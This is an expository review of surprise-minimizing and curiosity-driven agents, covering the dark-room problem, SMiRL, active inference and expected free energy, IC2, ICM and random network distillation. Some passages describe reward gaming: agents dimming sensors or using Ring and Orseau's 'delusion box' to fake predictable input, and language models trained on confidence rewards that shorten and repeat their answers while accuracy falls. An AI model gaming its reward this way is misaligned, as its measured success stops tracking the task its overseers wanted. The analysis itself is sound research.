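In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer with a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else keeps the body in its expected state. People would still want to leave it. If the optimistic predictions also cover friends and hikes, then they are just the person's desires, which the theory was meant to replace with predictions. Pessimistic predictions are even harder to explain. A person who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, but an urge to fulfill that prediction would lead them to drink more.

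In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that leaving the room raises surprise now but lowers it later, because an agent that explores learns to predict more. The next section examines the mathematics behind this claim. Sun and Firestone ask over what period surprise should fall, and mention terminally ill patients who finally take the trip they always wanted. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, Klein (2020) argues that a theory with "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" lacks what it needs to explain motivation.

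For an agent that someone builds, the charge of triviality can be made exact. Suppose the designer fixes the expectations $p(s)$ in advance, so that experience never changes them, and rewards the agent with $\log p(s)$. Now take any ordinary reward $r(s)$ over a finite set of states and define

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} e^{r(s')}.$$

Any reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state can be written as a surprise reward with fixed expectations. Setting $p(s) = e^{r(s)}/Z$ gives $\log p(s) = r(s) - \log Z$. The term $\log Z$ is the same in every state, so it does not affect which policy is best in episodes of fixed length. For example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess becomes one that "expects" to win. Fixed expectations get an agent out of the dark room, but only because the designer has put a task reward into them.

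### An agent with no built-in preferences

Friston's answer doesn't work for a SMiRL agent, whose model starts afresh in each episode and soon expects whatever the agent has been seeing. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same distinction within Friston's framework. Without preferences, minimizing free energy amounts to making the model fit the surroundings, which is easy in a dark room. Species-specific expectations make the room a bad place for a human, though perhaps not for a bat. Seth and colleagues' argument doesn't help SMiRL much either, because the agent has a reason to accept surprise now only if that will spare it more surprise later, and a room that stays dark won't surprise it later.

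Designers can give a SMiRL agent preferences by filling its data set beforehand, as Berseth and colleagues did with eight example walks. But if the program counts the 2,048 states in those walks like any others, a long enough episode will outweigh them.

For an agent with no built-in preferences, the remaining answer to the dark-room problem is that it will never find a dark room, because, as Berseth and colleagues argue, realistic environments keep disturbing it. Whether this is true depends on the environment. In their own example, a robot builds a shelter against changing weather. The finished shelter is a dark room, and the reward gives the robot no reason to leave. The safe room in HauntedHouse is similar, because the agent needs skill to reach it but none to stay. In Tetris, however, the pieces keep coming and the agent must keep placing them.

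The argument therefore fails when the agent can easily reach a quiet place, as in Hugessen and colleagues' static maze. Real buildings also have cupboards and cellars, so a household robot trained to minimize surprise might find a dark room within seconds.

### Sensing less

An agent can also stay where it is and take in less. The television from the first section shows one of eight equally likely images at each step, which is 3 bits of entropy. If the agent's camera registers only whether the image is bright or dark, and four of the images are bright, the entropy falls to 1 bit. With the shutter closed it is zero. In general, if the observation is a fixed function $f$ of the state,

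$$H(f(s)) \le H(s),$$

because processing can merge different states but can't create differences between them. An agent that chooses $f$ and gets its reward for predictable observations will do best with an $f$ that always returns the same value. Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, reaches the same conclusion without the formula. If surprise depends only on how often raw sensations occur, an agent should block out its senses altogether.

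SMiRL's bell-curve reward has a further loophole in its term $-\log\sigma_i$, which grows as a pixel varies less. If the agent could dim its camera tenfold from the start of an episode, every $\sigma_i$ would shrink tenfold and each pixel would add $\ln 10$, about 2.3, to the reward at every step. With the 130 pixels of the shrunken Doom image this comes to about 299 a step, although the fireballs would be just as numerous. (A lower limit on $\sigma_i$ would cap the gain.)

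Berseth and colleagues' agents could not do this, because they could neither choose nor adjust their sensors. The learned image features are also fairly safe, since the autoencoder learns to reconstruct images, not to raise the reward. If it also learned from the surprise reward, the easiest solution would be to compress every image to the same numbers.

### What the model counts as surprising

Even if the agent can't alter its sensors, someone has to decide which features of an observation the model describes. Thornton illustrates this with four imaginary robot cameras that film football matches. All four minimize surprise and see a blob of pink pixels in the corner of the image.

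| Camera | Basis of its probabilities | Surprise at the pink blob | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on three-dimensional objects | Moderate | Moves about to sharpen the blob's outline and hits a barrier |
| MIN2 | Statistics of the whole image | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | Texture of neighboring pixels | High | Wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
| MIN4 | Events as people understand them | Extremely high | Flees, because the blob is an elephant on the pitch |

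Thornton uses the cameras as a thought experiment to argue that "reduce surprise" is compatible with almost any behavior until someone specifies the probabilities. Clark answers that selection would set them, since only cameras that behave suitably would survive. Friston adds that one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that either evolution or a camera designer would select it. But for a machine, the designer would still have to choose the probabilities.

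The choice of what to compute surprise from matters just as much for a real robot. As a robot walks across a city, its joint angles repeat with every stride, but its camera view keeps changing. A surprise reward computed from the joint angles penalizes the robot little for the journey, while one computed from the images penalizes it most of the way. With the same learning algorithm, the robot might walk under the first reward and stand facing a wall under the second.

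### The delusion box

The most direct way to avoid surprise is to replace the input. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this with a hypothetical device that they call the delusion box. They split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a box between that world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action for the world and a program for the box. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program $d_t$, and the agent receives

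$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It represents any way an agent could tamper with its own input, such as putting a photograph in front of its camera.

Ring and Orseau's agents are idealized. Each considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each one a prior weight, and discards those that contradict what it has observed. After a history $h$, the remaining environments have total weight $\rho(h)$. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly and 0 otherwise. The knowledge-seeking agent gets a utility of $-\rho(h)$ at a distant future step, so it acts to rule out as much of the prior weight as possible by then.

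To compare them, suppose there are sixteen equally weighted environments, and the agent has already ruled out the eight that don't contain a delusion box. The remaining eight differ only in the next three observations the inner environment will produce. Each observation is 0 or 1, and each possible sequence belongs to one environment.

| Over the next three steps | The box always returns 0 | The box changes nothing |
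|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, on average | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight of the environments still possible | 1/2 | 1/16 |

The prediction-seeker programs the box to return zeros, which it can predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone because the zeros would be the same in all eight environments and so rule none of them out, whereas each real observation eliminates half of those that remain.

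Ring and Orseau's general argument has the same structure. A prediction-seeker makes a limited number of errors before it identifies its environment, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. It needs fewer errors to learn that it has a delusion box than to learn everything about the world behind it. Once it believes it has the box, it stops watching the world, which might cause more errors. By contrast, the knowledge-seeker can't bring $\rho(h)$ below the total weight of environments with a box unless it looks past the box.

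These results are supported by arguments, not theorems. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists, and no computer could run the agents exactly. The result is still relevant to practical agents because any reward for correct prediction, including SMiRL's, goes up when the input becomes constant.

The knowledge-seeker avoids the box, but it has a weakness that is not apparent in Ring and Orseau's setting. Their environments are deterministic programs, so every unpredicted observation rules out some programs and counts as knowledge. A television showing random images would therefore keep the agent watching, because each image eliminates all the programs that would have shown a different one. The agent gets more utility the less probable its history is, so it is close to an agent that seeks surprise.

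Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In the case they examine, the agent can turn into a simple program that leaves the box switched off. It would then observe a complex world directly and make many prediction errors, so the prediction-seeker has a reason to stay alive. But avoiding danger requires information about the world, and gathering it also causes errors. As in Berseth and colleagues' Tetris, the reward favors survival only because of what happens after death. If there were nothing to mispredict after death, the reward would give the prediction-seeker no reason to avoid it.

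One proposed remedy is to compute the agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its input. Covering its camera would then gain the agent nothing, because its model would still contain a flickering television. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid the problem, but points out that it requires an accurate model. An agent with a wrong model may harm itself, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

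### Rewarding language models for confidence

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with rewards that look much like surprise minimization. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At position $t$ it assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and then draws one. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward an answer of $T$ tokens with the average of the negative entropies:

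$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model puts all its probability on one token at every position. The model gets no feedback on whether its answer is right.

In SMiRL, $p$ describes states that the environment helps to produce. Here $p_t$ is the policy itself, so the reward makes the model's own output predictable, but the environment may not become any more predictable. For example, a Tetris player that always drops its piece in the left column has perfectly predictable actions and soon has a full board.

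Confidence can still be a useful signal if a model tends to be right when it is confident, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that this was often the case. Rewarding confidence raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on competition mathematics problems and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the harder AIME exam. A reward for correct formatting alone gave 77.4% and 15.6%, as did a reward assigned at random, so a small part of the gain had nothing to do with confidence. On grade-school problems, where the model started at 90.6%, the confidence reward added almost nothing. For every benchmark except the grade-school one, the researchers trained and tested on the same problems, though the training did not use the answers.

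Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of its attempts and another in 40%, and gives only one wrong answer to each. Training that sharpens whatever the model already favors will push the first question to 100% and the second to 0%. Accuracy improves only if there are more questions of the first kind than of the second. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can "fail catastrophically" when a model is confidently wrong.

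Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs using four confidence rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. With the entropy reward described above, the share of correct programs peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps. A model rewarded for passing tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps and was still improving, while accuracy had plateaued or declined under all four confidence rewards. Under the worst of them, it fell to 9.3% by step 200.

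During that training, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model rewarded for passing tests. Repetition rose at least seventeenfold. Both changes make sense because the reward is an average over tokens. Working through a hard problem involves many uncertain choices, so leaving out the work raises the average. Repetition also raises it, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict. Measured confidence kept rising as the model made its own text more predictable, much like an agent that avoids surprise by staying in a dark room.

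The same thing can happen in mathematics. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports training runs on two small models in which confidence rose while accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero. *Two is better than one* (2026) identifies uncontrolled entropy minimization as the main cause of such collapses, and combines two internal rewards with a regularization term to limit them. As a simpler precaution, Jin and colleagues recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, or putting the effort into obtaining rewards that check whether the program works.

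## Whether minimizing surprise already includes seeking information

Seth and colleagues argued that an agent leaves a dark room because exploring lowers its surprise in the long run, even though it raises it at first. If they are right, a surprise-minimizing agent does not need a separate curiosity drive. The claim comes from active inference, the part of Friston's free-energy principle that deals with action.

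The principle starts from a creature that can't see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation $o$ and has to guess the hidden state $x$ behind it. The creature has a model $p(o,x)$ of how states and observations go together, and its guess is a distribution $q(x)$. The free energy of that guess is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(o,x)] = -\log p(o) + D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\Vert\,p(x \mid o)\big).$$

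The term $-\log p(o)$ is the surprise of the observation. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the guess is from the correct answer under Bayes' rule. It is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprise. A better guess brings free energy down toward the surprise, but the creature can lower the surprise itself only by acting to change what it observes next.

This formula applies to observations the agent has already made, but to choose a plan, the agent needs to score observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference uses a second quantity for this, the expected free energy.

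### Expected free energy, term by term

For a plan $\pi$, which is a sequence of actions, the expected free energy of one future step is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[-\log \tilde p(o)] - I(x;o) - I(\theta; x, o),$$

and the agent chooses plans for which it is low. The distribution $\tilde p(o)$ is fixed in advance and gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers, so $\mathbb{E}[-\log \tilde p(o)]$ is the expected surprise measured against the agent's preferences. $I(x;o)$ is the information that the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, and $I(\theta;x,o)$ is what it expects to learn about the dynamics $\theta$. (Active-inference papers often call this last term "novelty", which is not the sense of the word used in the earlier sections.) Many versions leave out the dynamics. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) includes them, with separate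 information terms for separate groups of parameters.

Suppose an agent is in a cold cabin with two levers. One starts a heater and the other a fan, and which is which changes at random every night. At the second step the agent must pull a lever. At the first step it can do one of four things:

- wait, facing a blank wall;
- read a label that identifies tonight's heater lever;
- press an unfamiliar button, which always lights a lamp in the same colour, either red or green, though the agent doesn't know which;
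- watch the television from the first section, with its eight equally likely images.

The hidden state is tonight's heater lever, the lamp's colour is part of the cabin's rules, and the agent treats the television images as noise.

| First move | Information about tonight's lever | Information about the rules | Noise | Entropy of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
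| Read the label | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Press the button | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Watch television | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 90% to a warm room and 10% to a cold one. A warm room then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a cold one 3.32 bits. The agent has no preference among the things it might see at the first step.

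Standard active inference scores a whole sequence of actions in advance, without allowing for what the agent will have seen along the way. The plan "read the label, then pull the left lever" has an expected surprise of 1.74 bits at the second step, because on half of all nights the left lever starts the fan. Waiting and then pulling the left lever also gives 1.74. The preferences therefore provide no reason to read the label, and it is the information term that favors reading it, by 1 bit. Once the agent has read the label it scores its options again and pulls the heater lever, for a surprise of 0.15 bits. (Pulling a lever also reveals which one works the heater, but the standard version credits every plan with that bit.)

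The button gets the same credit as the label, although knowing the lamp's colour won't help warm the cabin. The television gets no credit, but it would get 3 bits at every step if the designer included its picture in the hidden state.

### What a reward-seeker would pay to look

An agent with no information term can also have a reason to read the label. If it takes into account that it can use what it reads, it expects 0.15 bits of surprise after reading and 1.74 after waiting, so reading lowers its expected surprise by 1.59 bits. This is called Bayes-optimal planning, and doing it exactly takes far too much computation for most tasks.

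Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses this to explain what the information term does. He proves that the term lowers an upper bound on how much reward an agent loses compared with a Bayes-optimal agent, because it partly makes up for planning as if no observations were coming. This doesn't guarantee that the actual loss is smaller. The proof also assumes at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) of information gain at every step, which Wei calls conservative, and preferences strong enough that reward outweighs the information term.

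The strength of the agent's preferences matters in the cabin example. Suppose the agent must cross an unpleasant corridor to reach the label. With the 90% preference for warmth, a Bayes-optimal agent will accept a penalty of up to 1.59 bits for crossing, while the standard active-inference agent will accept only up to 1 bit. If the preference for warmth is only 60%, the Bayes-optimal agent will accept up to 0.29 bits, but the active-inference agent will still accept up to 1 bit. The active-inference agent would accept the same penalty for the lamp.

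### Why the direct extension penalizes information

The information term is useful, but whether it follows from minimizing free energy is a separate question, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) examine in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* The usual argument was that an agent whose every state minimizes free energy must also expect its plans to minimize it, since otherwise it would not be that kind of agent. On this argument, it should pick the plan with the lowest free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues answer that more than one quantity could be the free energy of the future, and that expected free energy is not the obvious one.

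The direct way to extend free energy is to keep its formula and average it over the observations that the agent predicts. Letting $x$ now stand for everything the agent doesn't know, including the rules, the two candidates are

$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid o) - \log \tilde p(o,x)],$$

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid \pi) - \log \tilde p(o,x)].$$

They differ only in the belief that comes first. $F_{\text{future}}$ has the belief that the agent will hold after the observation, and $G$ has the one it holds before. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between these beliefs is exactly the information the observation brings, so

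$$G(\pi) = F_{\text{future}}(\pi) - I(x;o).$$

Expected free energy is the direct extension with the information gain subtracted. Since the agent minimizes the result, subtracting information makes it attractive.

What the direct extension does without this subtraction is easiest to see when $\tilde p$ is simply the agent's own forecast, so that only unpredictability counts. If the agent also infers correctly, $F_{\text{future}}$ is the entropy of the observation, which the identity from the first section splits into information and remaining noise:

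$$H(o) = I(x;o) + H(o \mid x).$$

An agent that minimizes the sum avoids both. In the cabin it scores waiting at 0 bits, the label and the button at 1 each, and the television at 3, so it waits. It treats the label the same as a television with two pictures.

Preferences soften the penalty without turning it into a reward. If they concern outcomes and inference is exact, $F_{\text{future}}$ equals the expected surprise under the preferences, $\mathbb{E}[-\log \tilde p(o)]$, which gives information no credit of its own. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, rewrite that quantity as

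$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \tilde p(o)] = D_{KL}\big(p(o)\,\Vert\,\tilde p(o)\big) + H(o).$$

When the outcomes of two plans are equally far from the preferred distribution, the plan whose outcomes have less entropy scores better, even though it usually offers less to learn.

The subtraction also weakens the link to surprise. *Scaling active inference* (2019) presented expected free energy as a bound on expected surprise, but if the agent's inference is good, it is a lower bound. Free energy proper is an upper bound, so minimizing it limits surprise. An agent can lower its expected free energy by gaining information while its surprise stays the same, as happens when the agent in the cabin presses the button. Millidge and colleagues accept that the gap closes once there is nothing left to learn, and they do not object to expected free energy as a practical way to encourage exploration.

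They propose replacing it with the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. With exact inference this equals $\mathbb{E}[-\log\tilde p(o)] - H(o)$, so the agent is rewarded for the whole entropy of its observations, including noise. At the first step in the cabin, where the agent is indifferent between outcomes, this reward is 1 bit for the label and 3 bits for the television. The proposal has a cleaner derivation than expected free energy, but it brings back the problem of rewarding noise, which the information term avoided.

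The objection applies to scoring steps one at a time. Millidge and colleagues themselves say that Bayes-optimal exploration probably requires a model of several connected steps. A surprise-minimizer that plans ahead can reduce its total surprise by reading the label first. Reading brings 1 bit of surprise, because the agent can't predict what the label says, and the warm room adds 0.15, for a total of 1.15 bits. Waiting and guessing brings 1.74 bits on average. If the preference for warmth is only 60%, the totals are 1.74 for reading and 1.03 for guessing, so the agent guesses. But even then, if a lever works only once and the room stays warm or cold for the next four steps, reading saves about 1.17 bits, more than the 1 bit it adds. Seth and colleagues' claim is therefore true for some agents and false for others, depending on how much surprise the information will save and for how long.

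### The reply from active inference

One way active-inference researchers have defended the information term is to start from it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes expected free energy as expected information gain with costs or constraints added, and *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) similarly treats preferences as limits on information seeking. This is a reasonable way to design an agent, but it assumes curiosity and so gives up the claim that curiosity follows from avoiding surprise.

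Another defence comes from physics, where Wei notes that researchers have derived expected free energy by describing how a system that persists over time behaves, without referring to what makes a decision good. The derivation assumes a "precise agent", one whose future actions and observations have matching entropy, and it is an open question whether real environments satisfy this.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) gives the most direct reply, recovering expected free energy from ordinary free energy by changing the model. It adds "epistemic priors", which make some plans more probable before the agent considers its goals. One favors states that give clear observations, and another favors observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters. Minimizing the ordinary free energy of this enlarged model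 gives the expected free energy plus a complexity term.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, work out what the added priors amount to. Minimizing the free energy of a model that has only preferences gives no drive to gather information. To get one, they have to add entropy terms to the objective, including

$$2H(o \mid x,\theta) - H(o \mid x) = H(o \mid x,\theta) - I(o;\theta \mid x),$$

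which penalizes noisy observations and rewards information about the parameters. A further term, the entropy of the agent's actions in each state, fixes a different problem. Without it, the inference can treat a lucky outcome as something the agent chose. On three grid worlds, planning with all the terms did better than planning without the action term or without the information terms.

This settles much of the technical dispute, though not in favor of the original claim. Free-energy minimization can produce exploration if the model contains a prior that favors exploring. But the designer has then supplied the motive to explore, as with the fixed expectations in the previous section. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute everything specific to active inference to the choice of entropy terms.

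### When looking serves calm

An agent can still seek information to make its world calm. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds such an agent by changing what has to be calm. SMiRL scores the agent's observations, so an agent that sees only part of its surroundings can do well by looking away from anything surprising. The paper points out that Friston's argument for why calm observations imply a calm world assumes a one-to-one correspondence between the two, which fails for any agent with a limited view.

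Their agent has a learned model of the whole environment, including things out of sight. At each step the model produces a belief $q_t$, a probability distribution over hidden states. The average of the beliefs so far in the episode, $\bar q$, summarizes which states the agent believes the world has been in. The agent tries to keep the entropy of this average low. The entropy stays high when an object moves around unseen, and also when the agent watches the object move, because its position keeps changing, so the agent has to both find the object and stop it.

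Rhinehart and colleagues compared five rewards. In the table, $p_t$ is the model's prediction of the current state from the one before.

| Reward | Formula | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Niche creation | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log \bar q\,]$ | In Doom, shot the first monsters and then kept facing the cleared area |
| Certainty | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log q_t]$ | In Doom, much the same, with fewer kills |
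| State information gain | $D_{KL}(q_t \Vert p_t)$ | Found moving objects and watched them |
| IC2 | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log \bar q - \log q_t]$ | Found moving objects and stopped them |
| Niche creation plus information gain | Sum of the two | Stopped or trapped objects, but mostly watched monsters in Doom |

The niche creation reward is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs instead of observations. The main method, IC2 ("intrinsic control via information capture"), adds the entropy of the current belief to this reward. Rhinehart and colleagues say the added term encourages exploration.

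Taken literally, the IC2 formula can score an agent higher for never looking for an object than for finding it, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a particle moves at random among 16 cells, and an agent that never looks for it believes all 16 equally likely throughout an episode of 100 steps. Niche creation gives that agent $-4$ bits a step, or $-400$ in total. IC2 gives it 0, the highest possible score, because its belief never changes. An agent that searches for ten steps, then finds the particle and stops it, gets about $-80$ bits under niche creation and about $-40$ under IC2, so only niche creation favors the search. The trained IC2 agents did not learn to avoid searching, however. The extra exploration in training may explain this, or a learned model's beliefs about unseen objects may be less steady than the example assumes.

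### Three places with something to stop

TwoRoom has an empty room and a room with moving particles. Its larger version is a 15-by-15 grid with five particles, and the agent sees a 5-by-5 patch of the grid. A "tag" action permanently stops a particle in view. In a 3D room, a box bounces around until the agent freezes it or pins it against a wall. The Doom level DefendTheCenter puts the agent in the middle of an arena, where it can turn and shoot approaching monsters. Episodes last 100, 150 and 500 steps, respectively.

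The baselines were SMiRL, random actions, a method that rewards empowerment (how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes), and an "oracle" with access to hidden information, which gave a rough estimate of how well an agent could do. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps with 3 random seeds and tested each seed on 50 episodes.

IC2 and the combined reward gave agents the most control. Rhinehart and colleagues report that their method came close to the oracle in several environments, without any task reward. SMiRL agents tended to hide from the moving objects, and they saw and stopped few of them. The empowerment agents didn't gain control either, though in TwoRoom and the 3D room they looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than random agents did. In the 3D room, the IC2 agent usually walked to the box and froze it. The combined agent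 tended to pin the box against the wall and let it bounce, perhaps because a box that still moves a little keeps providing information.

The experiments used only three seeds, and the combined reward varied a good deal between runs. Rhinehart and colleagues also chose environments with moving things that the agent could affect, and in two of them a single action stops an object permanently. The experiments still show that rewarding predictability can make an agent seek out unpredictable things, provided that the reward covers the whole environment. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with such a reward might learn to trap or disable each other, and that a robot among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, since a trapped animal is easier to predict.

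The method still needed curious exploration so that the agent could learn what kinds of things there were to control. An agent whose model doesn't contain the particles has no uncertainty about them to reduce, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a second policy to go wherever seven versions of the model disagreed. They used its data to train the world model but not the surprise-minimizing policy.

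### Information as a means and for its own sake

An agent seeks information as a means when the information is valuable only for improving later choices. This is why the Bayes-optimal agent in the cabin reads the label and ignores the button. SMiRL's search for the safe room in HauntedHouse and the IC2 agents' search for the particles were also of this kind. A surprise-minimizing agent stops searching when looking further would not make its future less surprising. It may never start if it plans only one step ahead, can't act on what it finds, or has a reward that ignores whatever is out of view.

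An agent seeks information for its own sake if its reward includes a term for learning, whether or not the learning is useful. Standard expected free energy has such a term. Wei shows that multiplying the preferences by a factor $\lambda$ divides the term's relative weight by the same factor. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) considers the limit in which preferences outweigh everything else. In this limit, if the agent knows the dynamics and infers exactly, the standard version maximizes reward one step ahead but not further. A recursive version, which takes future observations into account when planning, maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. The recursive version already values information that helps the agent get reward, so any weight left on the information term rewards learning for its own sake.

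The Doom agents rewarded only for state information gain turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth to keep it in the middle of the view. Because the monster moved at random, each new image gave them information about its position, much like a new throw of Belikov's die. They could have shot the monster, but a dead one would have given them no new information.

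## Rewarding prediction error, and the noisy-TV problem

A model usually predicts badly where it has seen little data, and prediction-error curiosity relies on this. An agent rewarded whenever its model is wrong should go to the parts of its environment it knows least. Its predictions there should then improve until the reward runs out, and the agent should move on.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes a controller that chooses actions and a "world model" that learns to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. His other paper of that year, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), rewards the controller for the world model's mistakes. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

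$$r_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

the distance between the next state that the model predicted and the one that occurred. Schmidhuber already knew that it had a weakness. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* instead rewards changes in how reliable the predictions are, and he tested that version in an environment with built-in randomness. The next section takes up this alternative.

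The weakness exists because a prediction can be wrong for several reasons, and only one of them is a reason to explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four:

| Why the error is high | Example | Does more experience lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen few similar cases | A room the agent has just entered | Yes |
| The outcome is random | A coin toss | No |
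| The model lacks information or is too simple | A lift whose buttons the agent can't see | No |
| Training has not found the best model available | A network stuck on a poor solution | Not necessarily |

Much of the work on curiosity since then has tried to choose a prediction problem in which the first cause dominates.

### Predicting only what the agent's actions reveal

Pixel-by-pixel error in predicting the next camera image is a poor curiosity reward. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf correctly, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't matter to it. They distinguish things the agent can control, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by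 someone else), and things it can't control and that don't affect it. They argue that good features would describe the first two kinds and ignore the third, which includes the leaves.

Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) tries to learn such features with three neural networks:

- An encoder turns each state $s_t$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s_t)$.
- An inverse model receives $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action the agent took between them.
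- A forward model receives $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

The reward is the forward model's error,

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets its size. The encoder learns from the inverse model's mistakes, so it has a reason to keep whatever helps identify the action and no reason to keep anything else. Leaves move in the same way whether the agent turns left or right, so they don't help.

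*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder in ICM learns only from the inverse model. If it were also trained to reduce the forward model's error, it could do so by encoding every image identically. Prediction would then be perfect, and the curiosity reward would always be zero.

The features don't quite match what Pathak and colleagues wanted, however. A car coming toward the agent doesn't help the inverse model infer which action the agent just took, at least until it hits the agent, so the model's loss doesn't train the encoder to represent the car. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that such features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

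Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room Doom map where the only task reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the same learning algorithm without curiosity failed, while the ICM agent learned the task quickly. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs. Each method had three runs, so this was presumably two out of three. A version that predicted pixels instead of features never succeeded from 350 steps.

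They also replaced 40% of the image with white noise and repeated the test from 270 steps. ICM still reached a perfect score, but the pixel version, which had solved the task without noise, did much worse. The agent's actions did not affect the noise in this test, so the inverse model could not use it.

In Super Mario Bros., with curiosity as the only reward, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It never got past a pit at 38% of the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Pathak and colleagues also found that further curiosity training can make an agent perform worse. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 97.5 after more curiosity training there. They explain that the agent could not get past a hard point and was already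 familiar with everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly got worse.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues introduced in their other 2018 paper, doesn't predict the future at all. It uses a target network $f$, whose weights are random and never change, and a predictor network $\hat f$, which learns to copy the target's output on the observations the agent has met. The reward for an observation $x$ is the remaining difference:

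$$r(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The random network's output has no meaning, but it is always the same for a given $x$, and researchers can choose a predictor capable of matching it. This removes randomness in the target and an overly simple model as causes of error. The remaining error depends mostly on how many similar observations the predictor has trained on, so RND's reward effectively measures novelty.

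Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of another digit, and found that the more examples of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new ones. The test also answered the objection that a perfect learning algorithm could make the predictor identical to the target, which would make the reward zero even for things the agent has never seen. This did not happen with ordinary training.

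RND and ICM respond differently to a coin toss. The agent sees either heads or tails, and after enough tosses RND's predictor has learned the target's output for both images. The reward then disappears, even though the next toss is still unpredictable. ICM's forward model would keep making errors. However, RND does not filter out irrelevant things, because nothing trains the target to ignore them, so it still gives some reward for leaves that never fall into the same pattern twice.

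Burda and colleagues used RND on six Atari games in which players rarely score. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's random features. Final average scores were:

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for forward prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
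| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
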